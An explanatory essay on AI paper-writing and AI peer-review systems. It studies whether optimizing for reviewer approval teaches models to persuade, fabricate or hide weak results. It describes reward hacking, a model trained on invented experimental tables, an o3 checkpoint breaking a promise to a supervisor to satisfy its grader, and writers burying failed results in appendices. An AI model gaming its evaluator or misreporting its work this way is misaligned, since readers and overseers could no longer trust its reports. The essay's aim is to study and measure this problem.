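# Automated paper writing, AI peer review, and whether optimizing for approval teaches models to persuade readers

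## What automated paper writers and reviewers do

An automated paper writer is an AI system that drafts or revises a research paper. Many of these systems also run the research, mostly in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and a language model can write them, run them and read the output. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns a review, a score or both. Developers now combine the two. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on one such research system, credits an earlier system, The AI Scientist, with popularizing the loop in which a system generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and then critiques it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed The AI Scientist with university researchers in Canada and Britain, and says the project took a year and a half from its start to publication in *Nature*.

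### From idea to manuscript

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist as a sequence of four phases. In the first, the system builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. One version also rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. The prompt for this phase casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper", so publication is part of the goal from the start.

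The next step is to run experiments. The more autonomous version writes and runs its own code, then branches out from the attempts that work, so the record of the project looks like a tree. It starts with a basic working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finishes with ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which parts matter. A language model chooses which working branch to extend based on measured performance, how training went and the quality of the plots. A second model, which can read images, checks the figures. If it flags an unclear label or a misleading chart, the system marks that branch as faulty and tries again.

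To write the manuscript, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, searches for papers to cite, and goes over the draft several times. In the last phase, a component called the Automated Reviewer reads the PDF and scores it.

An approval signal is a score or preference from a reader, human or AI, that someone uses to select or revise a writer's output or to train the writer. The AI Scientist uses such signals well before the final review, in the ratings of ideas and the judgments on plots.

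Plenty of the feedback in such a pipeline is of another kind. A program crashes or it doesn't. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe a system from Google Cloud AI Research in which nearly every stage has its own critic, a model that accepts the work, sends it back for refinement or discards it. In the middle of the pipeline the critic's question is whether the new method beats the best human-designed one on the same data. Near the end it is whether the review score is good enough, and then whether the paper meets the bar of the intended conference. The first question has an answer in the experiment's output, while the later ones depend on how a reader reacts. (The line is a little blurry, since a language model also reads the experiment's output.)

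*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a simpler setup. After its initial instructions, the research agent receives only fixed messages telling it to resume, a critique it has asked for, and the review. Apart from its own experiments and reading, its only substantive feedback is readers' opinions of its work.

### Three uses of an approval signal

Suppose a writer has tested a new training method on five datasets, and the method helped on three of them.

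The simplest use of a score is to choose among drafts. The automated writer produces, say, eight versions of the paper from the same results, an AI reviewer scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This can reward a draft for explaining the method better, but it can also reward one for moving two datasets with disappointing results to an appendix, or for being lucky, since a language model can give the same text different scores on different runs.

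A system can also use the review to revise. If the reviewer objects that the evidence is weak on two datasets, the writer could run more experiments to find out why. It could also narrow the claim to the kind of data where the method works, which makes the paper more correct without any new result. Or it could reword the passage so that the next reader is less likely to think of the objection. This last option is a presentation-only revision, which changes framing, wording or structure but not methods, data or results. ScientistTwo's design favors new experiments. Nam and colleagues describe a dedicated agent that answers the review by writing and running supplementary experiments, and another that can send the whole project back to the idea stage. A system that repeats the cycle of review and revision to raise the score forms a feedback loop. The final score alone doesn't show which kind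 of revision raised it.

In the third use, a developer trains the writer itself, adjusting its weights (the numbers its behavior depends on) so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. CycleResearcher, a system from 2025, is the standard example. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), one model learns to imitate human review scores, and its scores are the reward for a second model that writes papers. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) adds that the data came from past reviews at a major conference and that the training method was SimPO, which compares pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In the five-dataset example, if drafts with the bad results in the appendix usually won such comparisons, training would make the writer more likely to put bad results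 there.

The three uses differ in what carries over to later papers. Choosing and revising leave the writer's weights unchanged, so the next paper starts fresh. After training, the resulting inclination affects every later paper, including those no reviewer ever scores. Approval can therefore teach a writer mainly through training. But a system that stores notes on past reviews, or reads earlier papers by other copies of itself, can also carry habits forward with no change to its weights.

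### How conference review works

AI reviewers mostly imitate the review process of machine-learning conferences, the field's main publication venues. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Several researchers review each submission without knowing who wrote it. The authors then respond, and the reviewers discuss the paper with them and with one another. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs check that decisions are consistent across batches and help settle borderline cases.

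Reviewers write out strengths and weaknesses and also give numbers. NeurIPS's *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* (2024) set out a form that many AI reviewers resemble:

| Score | Range | What the reviewer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1–4 | The technical claims and methods, and whether the evidence supports the central claims |
| Presentation | 1–4 | Style, clarity and how well the paper relates itself to earlier work |
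| Contribution | 1–4 | The importance of the question, the originality and the value to the field |
| Overall | 1–10 | The recommendation, from very strong reject to award quality |
| Confidence | 1–5 | How sure the reviewer is of this assessment |

On the overall scale, a 3 means reject, for instance because of technical flaws or weak evaluation, and a 6 means weak accept. The guidelines give no formula for turning the sub-scores into the overall score, and the area chair does not simply take an average. Chairs may overrule unanimous reviewers, but they rarely do.

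Rating scales vary, which matters when comparing results. ICML (2026) uses an overall score from 1 to 6 (highest) and splits contribution into significance and originality.

Human review already contains a mild feedback loop, and authors have always had a reason to learn what reviewers like. Under ICLR's reviewer guide (2025), authors can revise their papers during the discussion, and reviewers can change their scores afterwards.

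The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist follows this procedure closely. A language model receives the paper and the NeurIPS guidelines and returns strengths, weaknesses, scores and a provisional decision. It does this five times independently, and then a model acting as area chair combines the five reviews into one decision. Wu and colleagues describe other designs, including models trained on large collections of expert reviews, teams of models that each examine one aspect of a paper, and models trained by reinforcement learning to write more useful criticism. A reviewer trained on human reviews can learn to reward polish as well as rigor, because it learns whatever the human reviewers responded to.

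### Why reviewers judge the text

A NeurIPS submission is a PDF with nine pages of main content, plus references and appendices. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code separately, but reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR don't have to read supplementary material. Reviewers who run the code must guard against security holes in it, since NeurIPS doesn't vet it. NeurIPS also accepts that some code won't run on an ordinary machine because it needs specialized hardware or paid software.

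Reviewers also have little time. ICLR allowed about three weeks for writing first reviews for its 2026 conference. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or a little over four each. Hardly anyone can repeat four sets of experiments in three weeks alongside a job. The NeurIPS confidence scale lets reviewers call themselves "fairly confident" without having carefully checked the mathematics and other details. In its guidelines for different types of contribution, NeurIPS (2026) doesn't expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line of a proof.

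The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets is an exception, because authors whose main contribution is software must release it at submission. The track's guidelines still let authors withhold code for an analytical paper if they justify it, and reviewers then decide whether the paper has enough detail for them to assess its claims without the code (NeurIPS, 2026).

A careful reader can tell from the text alone that a conclusion goes further than the table supports, that a comparison is missing, or that a step in a proof fails. But the reader usually can't tell whether anyone ran the experiment behind the table. ICLR reviewers may ask for additional experiments, but they get more text in reply. The Automated Reviewer has the same limitation because it works from the PDF, even though the pipeline that produced the PDF also holds the code and the logs. *pAI/MSc* emphasizes this problem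 and argues that a manuscript should rest on intermediate work that people can inspect, and that polished prose alone should count for little.

### Correctness, approval and audience models

Correctness means that a paper's claims are true and follow from work that was actually done. A paper with an invented table is incorrect even if the numbers happen to be right. Approval is a reader's favorable judgment, recorded as a score or a preference. Approval and correctness should go together much of the time, since reviewers rate soundness and good reviewers find errors. But reviewers can approve an incorrect paper when its flaws don't show in the text.

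An audience model is information that a system has about what its readers believe, notice and reward, and that it uses to shape what it writes. People use phrases like this loosely, and at least three different things can be taken for an audience model.

An automated writer may score well just because it has a fixed style that reviewers like. For example, it might open every paper with a list of contributions and print its best numbers in bold. It may have picked up these habits from training on reviewers' scores, but it would write the same way for any reader. Such a writer has learned the habits without learning anything about its readers that it could use elsewhere.

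A writer may instead adapt to the comments it receives. If a reader comments that the limitations section is too short, the writer produces a longer one. The information about what this reader wants is in the comment, so without the comment the writer has no more of it than before.

The strongest sense is a reusable representation of what a reader believes. A writer that has one can anticipate how a reader who hasn't commented yet will respond, even to a new paper on a new subject. If it learns that the reviewer is a theorist, it puts the idea of the proof near the beginning, and for an engineer it starts with running times. It could also work out where a particular reader is unlikely to look and put the weak result there.

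To tell these apart, a researcher could keep the results fixed, change only the intended reader, and see whether the text changes to suit that reader. A writer with one memorized style for theorists and another for engineers might pass an easy version of this test, so the readers and subjects should be unlike those in training. The boundary with adaptation is also unclear, because even answering a comment well takes some guessing about what the reviewer meant.

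Writing with a reader in mind is legitimate. NeurIPS asks its reviewers, under clarity, whether a paper adequately informs the reader, and it expects applied papers to explain their jargon to a machine-learning audience. Nobody can do that without some idea of what the audience already knows, so finding an audience model inside an automated writer would not show that anything had gone wrong. The writer can use that model to raise its score by defining a term where readers need it, which helps them judge the evidence. It can also raise its score by putting a failed experiment on page 30 of an appendix, which may leave readers thinking the evidence is better than it is.

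When developers optimize an automated writer for approval, it may learn to do research that is more often correct, or only to produce text that suits whoever is scoring it. It may also come to represent its human readers in the strongest of the three senses, or it may just learn a style and become good at answering comments.

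## Why a reward for approval could teach a writer to model its readers

A reward for approval could teach a writer to persuade, because a paper's score depends on what the reader perceives, and changing that perception is often easier than changing the facts. Optimization would then favor the easier option. A writer that knows something about its reader can influence the reader's perception more, so optimization would also favor learning about readers.

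The premise about perception is the safest of these, since reviewers work from a PDF with little time. The premise about effort is less certain. For the training method that helped on three of five datasets, finding out why it failed on the other two may take days of computing and may show that the method isn't much good, while moving those two results to an appendix takes one edit. But if the failures come from a simple bug, fixing it may be quick too, and honestly narrowing the claim takes no more work than wording it misleadingly.

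Optimization can lead a writer to exploit its evaluator even if no person or model intends to mislead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an optimizer doesn't have to represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping whatever scores well is enough to make an exploit common. Wahi cites a production system in which a language model judged other models' explanations. A prompt change that copied vocabulary the judge favored raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work. Optimization also can't reinforce a trick that the writer never tries.

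The argument so far implies only that a writer will learn habits that happen to please. Knowing the reader starts to raise its scores when readers differ. Suppose half the reviewers are theorists and half are engineers, and each adds a point for an opening suited to their own field and subtracts one for an opening suited to the other. A writer that always opens the same way gains nothing on average, while one that guesses the reader correctly three times in four gains half a point per paper (0.75 − 0.25). If a single AI reviewer with fixed tastes gives all the scores, the writer has no need to guess, and a memorized style scores as well as a model of the audience would.

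The writer may not have to learn to model its readers from scratch. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that language models infer attributes of their users, and that researchers can read and change these inferences in a model's internal state. Changing the intent that a model attributed to its user altered whether it refused the same request. Training for approval might only have to teach the model to apply this ability to reviewers.

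### Choosing the best of eight drafts

A small model shows how much of a higher score could come from correctness. Let

score = q + p + noise

where q is the paper's correctness as the reader perceives it and p is its appeal, meaning everything else about the text that pleases this reader. Suppose that across a writer's drafts the three parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Appeal varies more than correctness here because the drafts all report the same experiments, and there are more ways to phrase a result than to be right about it. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

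The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.225. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.424 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight drafts therefore raises the expected score by 1.424 × 1.225, or about 1.74.

Each part's share of this gain is proportional to its variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same rule for a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise. Correctness has a sixth of the variance, so it gains about 0.29, while appeal gains 1.16. The remaining 0.29 is luck, which would disappear if the same reviewer scored the chosen draft again. Selection has therefore made the paper slightly more correct, but a developer who attributed the whole rise in the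 score to better science would overestimate the improvement by a factor of six.

The problem gets worse if correctness and appeal conflict. For example, a candid account of limitations makes a paper more correct but may lower its score. If ρ is the correlation between q and p, the covariance of q with the total score is 0.25 + 0.5ρ, so selection raises q only if ρ is greater than −0.5.

| Correlation of correctness and appeal | Gain in score | From correctness | From appeal | From luck |
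|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.01 | +0.50 | +1.26 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1.74 | +0.29 | +1.16 | +0.29 |
| −0.5 | 1.42 | 0 | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| −0.8 | 1.19 | −0.26 | +1.02 | +0.43 |

In the bottom row the score still goes up by more than a point while the paper gets less correct.

In general, the turning point is minus the standard deviation of q divided by that of p. If knowing the reader lets the writer produce drafts that vary twice as much in appeal, the turning point moves from −0.5 to −0.25, so a much weaker negative correlation between correctness and appeal is enough to make selection harmful. Even with no correlation, the gain in correctness drops from 0.29 to 0.17, because more of the choices between drafts depend on appeal.

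### When more optimization makes things worse

With independent parts, this model is too optimistic because it can't produce over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. In the model, choosing the best of 100 drafts raises correctness by 0.51, compared with 0.29 for the best of eight, and a bigger batch would raise it further.

A rare exploit is enough to change that. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which could just as well be drafts of a paper. A good draft and a mediocre one each appear 49% of the time, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but an irrelevant feature greatly raises its score. The three drafts score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst one gets the highest score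 whenever it appears.

A single random draft then has an expected quality of 0.74. The highest-scoring of eight has an expected quality of 0.82, because it is usually the good draft. But a batch of 100 contains the rare draft 87% of the time, so expected quality falls to 0.47. Meanwhile, the expected score rises from 0.55 to 0.62 to 0.64. Someone who tested the scorer on a handful of ordinary drafts would have found it quite reliable.

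Gao and colleagues measured such curves with language models. They worked with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human. Smaller reward models learned to imitate it, and the researchers optimized a writer's answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When the system kept the best of n answers, the formula

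R = d(α − βd)

fitted the results well. R is the large model's score, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the writer's usual output (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The coefficients α and β depend on the imitator. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for batches of up to 60,000.

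Larger imitators, and imitators with more training data, held up better, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with better reviewers. But the stand-in human was itself a model of approval, so the experiment leaves out the gap that matters most for research papers, between what people approve and what is true. Gao and colleagues also thought the writers, which were GPT-3 models, were too weak to manipulate the reward actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

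Selecting outputs with an imperfect scorer doesn't have to make them worse. As Wahi notes, a scorer that gives everything the same undeserved bonus still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting by its scores does no damage. Developers can also keep correcting the scorer. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less than the one before.

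The eight-draft model understates the risk of real training in two more ways. Selection can only return a draft that the writer would have produced anyway, but training can make a rare trick routine. Also, q covers only the correctness that the reader perceives, so an invented table that looks plausible raises q as much as a real one would.

### Should AI systems model people at all?

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) proposed a more drastic response: putting more work into AI systems that don't model humans. Ramana Kumar was at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, but their main argument applies well to peer review.

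They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. They use "human model" to mean a model of those procedures. An accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval would count, and so would an AI reviewer that has learned from human scores, even if the writer it trains never learns to model its audience.

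Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the plan before building it. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about human judgment, a plan that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has also learned what inspectors approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the system may have made the plan look good without making it good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to students who study from past exams, whose marks are then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

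Peer review is also an audit. If a developer trains a writer on reviewers' scores and then submits its papers to similar reviewers, acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if the writer had never seen a review. How much weaker depends on whether a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, which is the earlier premise about effort. Kumar and Garrabrant state this condition but don't try to establish it.

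They also worry about bugs, because a system that can predict which mistakes people will make or which loopholes they will overlook needs only a small change to start exploiting them.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove all of the problem. If developers reject every system whose flaws they notice and keep adjusting until they notice none, they select for flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging, while a reward acts throughout training. They don't claim that their case is decisive, and they concede that it is hard to say what a useful system should do without referring to human judgment, and that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them.

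Garrabrant's main reason for the proposal had changed by the time he discussed it with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, in a conversation published in 2021. He expected it to be far easier to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people than to tell whether its thoughts about people are helpful or manipulative. If so, overseers might be able to enforce a ban on modelling people even if they couldn't enforce one on manipulating them.

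Shah first argued that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, whatever the source of its feedback. A physics system needs to know little about people, while a marketing system needs to know a lot. During the conversation, he accepted that the kind of feedback matters too. When people judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, their feedback contains much more information about them. For physics, he guessed ten times as much, but said he had made the number up.

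Human oversight gives a system a reason to learn about the humans it has to satisfy, so Garrabrant's proposal to avoid human models means giving up much of that oversight. Shah thought oversight could make AI systems much safer and wanted more work on it. In his summary of the conversation, he added that systems without human models would struggle with many useful tasks, though he and Garrabrant hardly discussed this. Garrabrant wasn't sure which approach was riskier. He argued mainly that avoiding human models was the neglected approach, and that neither looked good enough to justify ignoring the other.

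Automated research falls somewhere between Shah's two examples. Running an experiment is like his physics case, but writing it up takes some knowledge of readers, whether or not anyone rewards approval. A reward for approval can change how the writer uses this knowledge. A developer who agreed with Garrabrant could keep reviewers' scores away from the part of the system that runs and records experiments, but the writing would still need some other check.

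### Readers who are hard to fool

Misleading text is harder to get past a very good reader, who compares every conclusion with its table, asks for missing baselines and checks whether the experiments followed the methods section. A writer who invents a result has to make it agree with the other tables, the plots and the answers to follow-up questions, while a real result from a careful experiment mostly agrees with them already. The easiest way to win this reader's approval may therefore be to get things right.

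Modeling its readers could help a writer make a paper more accurate. If the writer expects a reviewer to ask whether a single component of the method accounts for all of the results, it has a reason to test that before submitting.

The eight-draft model can represent such a reader if correctness has a standard deviation of 1.0 and appeal has one of 0.5. Choosing the best of eight then raises correctness by 1.16 and appeal by only 0.29. The turning point moves to −2, but a correlation can't be lower than −1, so selection always helps.

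Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general result of this kind. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Let a be the variance of the true goal, b the variance of the error in the score, and c their covariance. If goal and error are jointly normal, then selecting for a very high score raises the expected goal in proportion to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. Even then, the higher the drafts score, the less accurately the score ranks them.

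The result depends on large errors being very rare. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and they tend to occur when the true goal is low. Selecting for high scores then pushes the true goal toward zero. So a reviewer that is right about nearly everything can still be unsafe to optimize against, because the writer may need to find only one bad blind spot. For a reviewer who sees only the PDF, an obvious candidate is whether the experiments took place at all.

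How much drafts vary in correctness also depends on what the writer can do. If every draft reports the same finished experiments, even an excellent reviewer can distinguish them by little except how honestly they describe those experiments. When a system can run new experiments in response to criticism, a competent reviewer has more differences to judge. I expect the case for competent readers to be strongest for such systems and weakest for those that can only rephrase.

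### Telling the explanations apart

If the writer scores higher after training, it may be doing better research, or it may have learned one reviewer's quirks, a style that most readers like, or a model of its audience. Three observations would help distinguish these explanations.

| What training taught | Does the text change with the described reader? | Do the gains carry over to new readers? | Correctness, measured separately |
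|---|---|---|---|
| Better research | Little | Yes | Rises |
| Habits that suit one reviewer | Little | Mostly not | Flat or falling |
| A style most readers like | Little | Yes | Flat or falling |
| An audience model | Yes | Yes, if the writer can tell who is reading | Could go either way |

Mixtures are likely, and the writer before training has to serve as the baseline, since it may already adapt to a described reader.

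In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether a model's behavior follows its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They trained copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

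A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize it as a test. The experiment did not involve research papers, but the same method would work for them. Researchers could train one copy of a writing model to believe that a conference's reviewers study appendices closely, and another to believe that they rarely open them. If both copies got the same five results and only the second moved the failures to the appendix, that would be strong evidence that the writer models its readers and uses that model to hide failures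 from them.

Current models don't always adjust to who is reading. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its reply, and others that only a private grader would. The wrong answer swayed the models about equally in both cases. Evidently a model can defer to a person without trying to please them, by giving an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. A writer that gives in to a reviewer's mistaken objection may be doing the same thing. The test leaves some doubt because every prompt said that only factual correctness counted, and a multiple-choice answer leaves little room for tailoring.

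If a writer trained on one AI reviewer's scores also does better with a different AI reviewer and with people from another field, it has learned more than the first reviewer's tastes. But this doesn't show that its papers are more correct, because readers can share a weakness for confident prose. Two AI reviewers may share more weaknesses than either does with a human expert.

Correctness therefore needs its own measurement, because a model can receive more reward and sound more expert while becoming less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes this happening to a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the reward rose and the model's answers gained citations, legal jargon and about 86 words each. But on 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

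Unlike legal test questions, new research doesn't come with an answer key. An evaluator can still rerun the code, compare the tables with the logs, or give the writer a dataset in which the true effect is already known. But these checks can miss a paper that hides a failed experiment without saying anything false. To catch that, the evaluator would have to ask readers what they believe about the method after reading the paper and compare their answers with the full results.

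## Training a paper writer on a simulated reviewer's score

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a paper-writing model, CycleResearcher, using review scores from a second model, CycleReviewer. Their paper, *CycleResearcher*, appeared in November 2024 and then at ICLR 2025, and its models are much weaker than today's.

### How CycleReviewer learned to score papers

To build CycleReviewer, the researchers trained Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, to reproduce reviews from ICLR 2024. They collected 4,991 papers with more than 16,000 reviewer comments and trained on 4,189 of the papers. CycleReviewer writes several reviews of each paper, from harshest to most favorable, and then a senior reviewer's decision. The writer's reward is the average of the overall scores.

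Testing such a model is hard because nobody knows a paper's true quality. Weng and colleagues used the average score from a paper's other human reviewers as a stand-in. By this measure, a single human reviewer was off by 1.16 points on average and CycleReviewer by 0.92. They report a 26.89% reduction in error, though these two figures give about 21%. Some of the advantage probably comes from averaging, since CycleReviewer's score combines several simulated opinions and the human's score is one opinion. The single human was slightly more accurate on the decision to accept or reject (75.4% against 74.2%). An AI reviewer that had learned the usual mistakes of human reviewers would do well on these tests.

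### From three drafts to a preference pair

Weng and colleagues also started the writer's training with imitation, using 12,696 accepted papers from major conferences between 2022 and 2024. The writer learned to produce each paper from its list of references and their abstracts. The team made three versions, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters.

The researchers next trained the writer on CycleReviewer's scores. They took only the reference lists from 4,152 recent papers, and the writer produced three drafts for each list. CycleReviewer scored the drafts, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair. Each round used a third of the data, and the updated writer then produced new drafts for the next round.

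The training method was SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log σ( (β/|w|) · log π(w|x) − (β/|v|) · log π(v|x) − γ ) − λ · log π(w|x)

Here x is the reference list, w is the winning draft and v is the losing one. The writer produces w from those references with probability π(w|x), and |w| is the length of w in tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The constant β sets the scale of the comparison, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last term, weighted by λ, is added to standard SimPO to raise the probability of the winning draft regardless of the loser.

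Suppose CycleReviewer gives one draft 5.8 and another 5.1. The winner is 10,000 tokens long and the writer assigns it a log-probability of −9,000, or −0.90 per token. The loser has 8,000 tokens and a log-probability of −6,800, or −0.85 per token, so the writer currently finds the worse-scoring draft slightly more natural. (Without the division by length, the longer draft would look far less probable mainly because it is longer.) With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside σ is

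2 × (−0.90) − 2 × (−0.85) − 0.5 = −0.60

which gives σ = 0.354 and a loss of 1.04, leaving out the last term. Suppose training moves the winner to −0.80 per token and the loser to −1.10. The number inside σ rises to 0.10 and the loss falls to 0.64.

The scores only determine which draft in a pair counts as better. They don't enter this calculation, so a pair scored 5.80 and 5.79 would have taught the writer just as much as a pair with a wider gap. If the gap is due to chance, the writer is still trained to favor the higher-scored draft.

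The two drafts share their references but differ in idea, method and results. The winning draft may have had a better idea, a clearer explanation or a more impressive table, and SimPO raises the probability of the whole draft whichever of these made it win.

### Experiments that nobody ran

The writer model made up the tables in these drafts. Weng and colleagues disclose this several times and explain that they had the model fabricate results to speed up training. The first stage of training had already taught it to do this by having it produce finished papers, including results, from a list of references.

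The order of writing makes this worse. The writer produces the title, abstract, introduction and method before the experimental setup and results. So it can claim a finding in the abstract before there are any numbers, and it then makes up numbers to match.

No experiment could affect the reward. If a proposed method would have failed in practice, the draft could still report that it worked, and CycleReviewer's input would show the same success as it would for a method that did work. The reward could still teach useful research skills, such as choosing a method that fits the problem, comparing it with the right alternatives and avoiding contradictions between sections. It could not teach the writer to drop an idea after a disappointing result, or to report that result honestly.

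The paper includes one example with real experiments. The 12-billion-parameter writer produced the opening sections and planned six groups of experiments. An OpenAI model, using The AI Scientist's software, then wrote the code, and the experiments took six hours and cost about $20. The writer received the results and wrote the remaining sections. By this account, the writer finished the abstract before the experiments ran, yet the abstract reports "consistent patterns" across several network configurations.

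### The scores

CycleReviewer gave these average scores to papers by people and by AI systems:

| Papers | Overall (1–10) | Soundness (1–4) | Presentation (1–4) | Contribution (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion | 5.38 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.55 |
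| CycleResearcher, 123 billion | 5.15 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 2.53 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 |

The preprints are 955 papers posted in September 2024, while The AI Scientist's average comes from only ten papers. The smallest writer's papers contain invented results, yet they scored as high as the preprints on soundness and higher overall. They scored lower on presentation, so good presentation doesn't explain their higher overall scores, at least as CycleReviewer rates it. The largest writer was built on the same base model as CycleReviewer and scored lowest of the three writers, so there is no obvious sign that CycleReviewer gives higher scores to papers from related models.

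To find out how much each part of the training contributed, Weng and colleagues removed one part at a time from the 12-billion-parameter writer:

| Version of the writer | Average score | Simulated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| One round of preference training instead of several | 5.21 | 32.9% |
| Imitation only | 5.12 | 29.8% |
| Preference training without the last term of the loss | 4.91 | 12.0% |

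Imitating accepted papers closed most of the gap in score between the writer and the preprints, and training on the reviewer's scores added another 0.24 points. Without the term that keeps the winning draft's probability from falling, the writer began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and it scored lower than it did with imitation alone.

Choosing among drafts raised the score much more than training did. When the researchers generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the average for accepted conference papers. If scores follow a normal distribution, that 1.66-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 0.66. Keeping the best of three drafts should then add about 0.56 points, more than twice the gain from preference training.

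### What human experts thought

Three experienced reviewers who specialize in natural language processing then judged papers by the 12-billion-parameter writer and The AI Scientist. Each reviewer read ten papers from each system without knowing their source, and followed the ICLR guidelines. The researchers asked them to look critically at the experimental design and flag flaws.

| Papers | Overall (1–10) | Soundness (1–4) | Presentation (1–4) | Contribution (1–4) |
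|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| The AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

For comparison, submissions to ICLR 2024 averaged about 5.5 from their own reviewers, and accepted papers averaged 6.4. CycleResearcher's papers scored higher than The AI Scientist's on every measure but scored below the average ICLR submission.

These papers were chosen as the best of 100. CycleReviewer gives such papers about 7.0 on average, but the experts gave them 4.8, which is 2.2 points lower. The experts may just have been strict, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap for The AI Scientist was only 0.7 points (though CycleReviewer and the experts may not have scored the same ten papers). The remaining 1.5 points or so fit the eight-draft model, in which much of a selected draft's higher score comes from appeal and luck. With ten papers from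 each system, this evidence is suggestive at most.

The experts gave the papers an average of 2.6 out of 4 for soundness, even though the experiments had never taken place. Weng and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew this. They also didn't ask the experts to judge papers from before the preference training, or papers that hadn't gone through selection, so the study can't show whether people would find the papers better or worse after either step.

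### Incentive and learned persuasion

CycleResearcher is strong evidence of an incentive to fabricate convincingly, since a more convincing fabrication could only help the writer's score. This incentive follows from the setup and would exist even if the writer had learned nothing.

There is little evidence on whether the writer learned to persuade. The average score rose by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale, which could have many causes, and Weng and colleagues don't report how the text changed. The papers may have claimed larger invented improvements, included shorter limitations sections, or proposed more sensible ideas.

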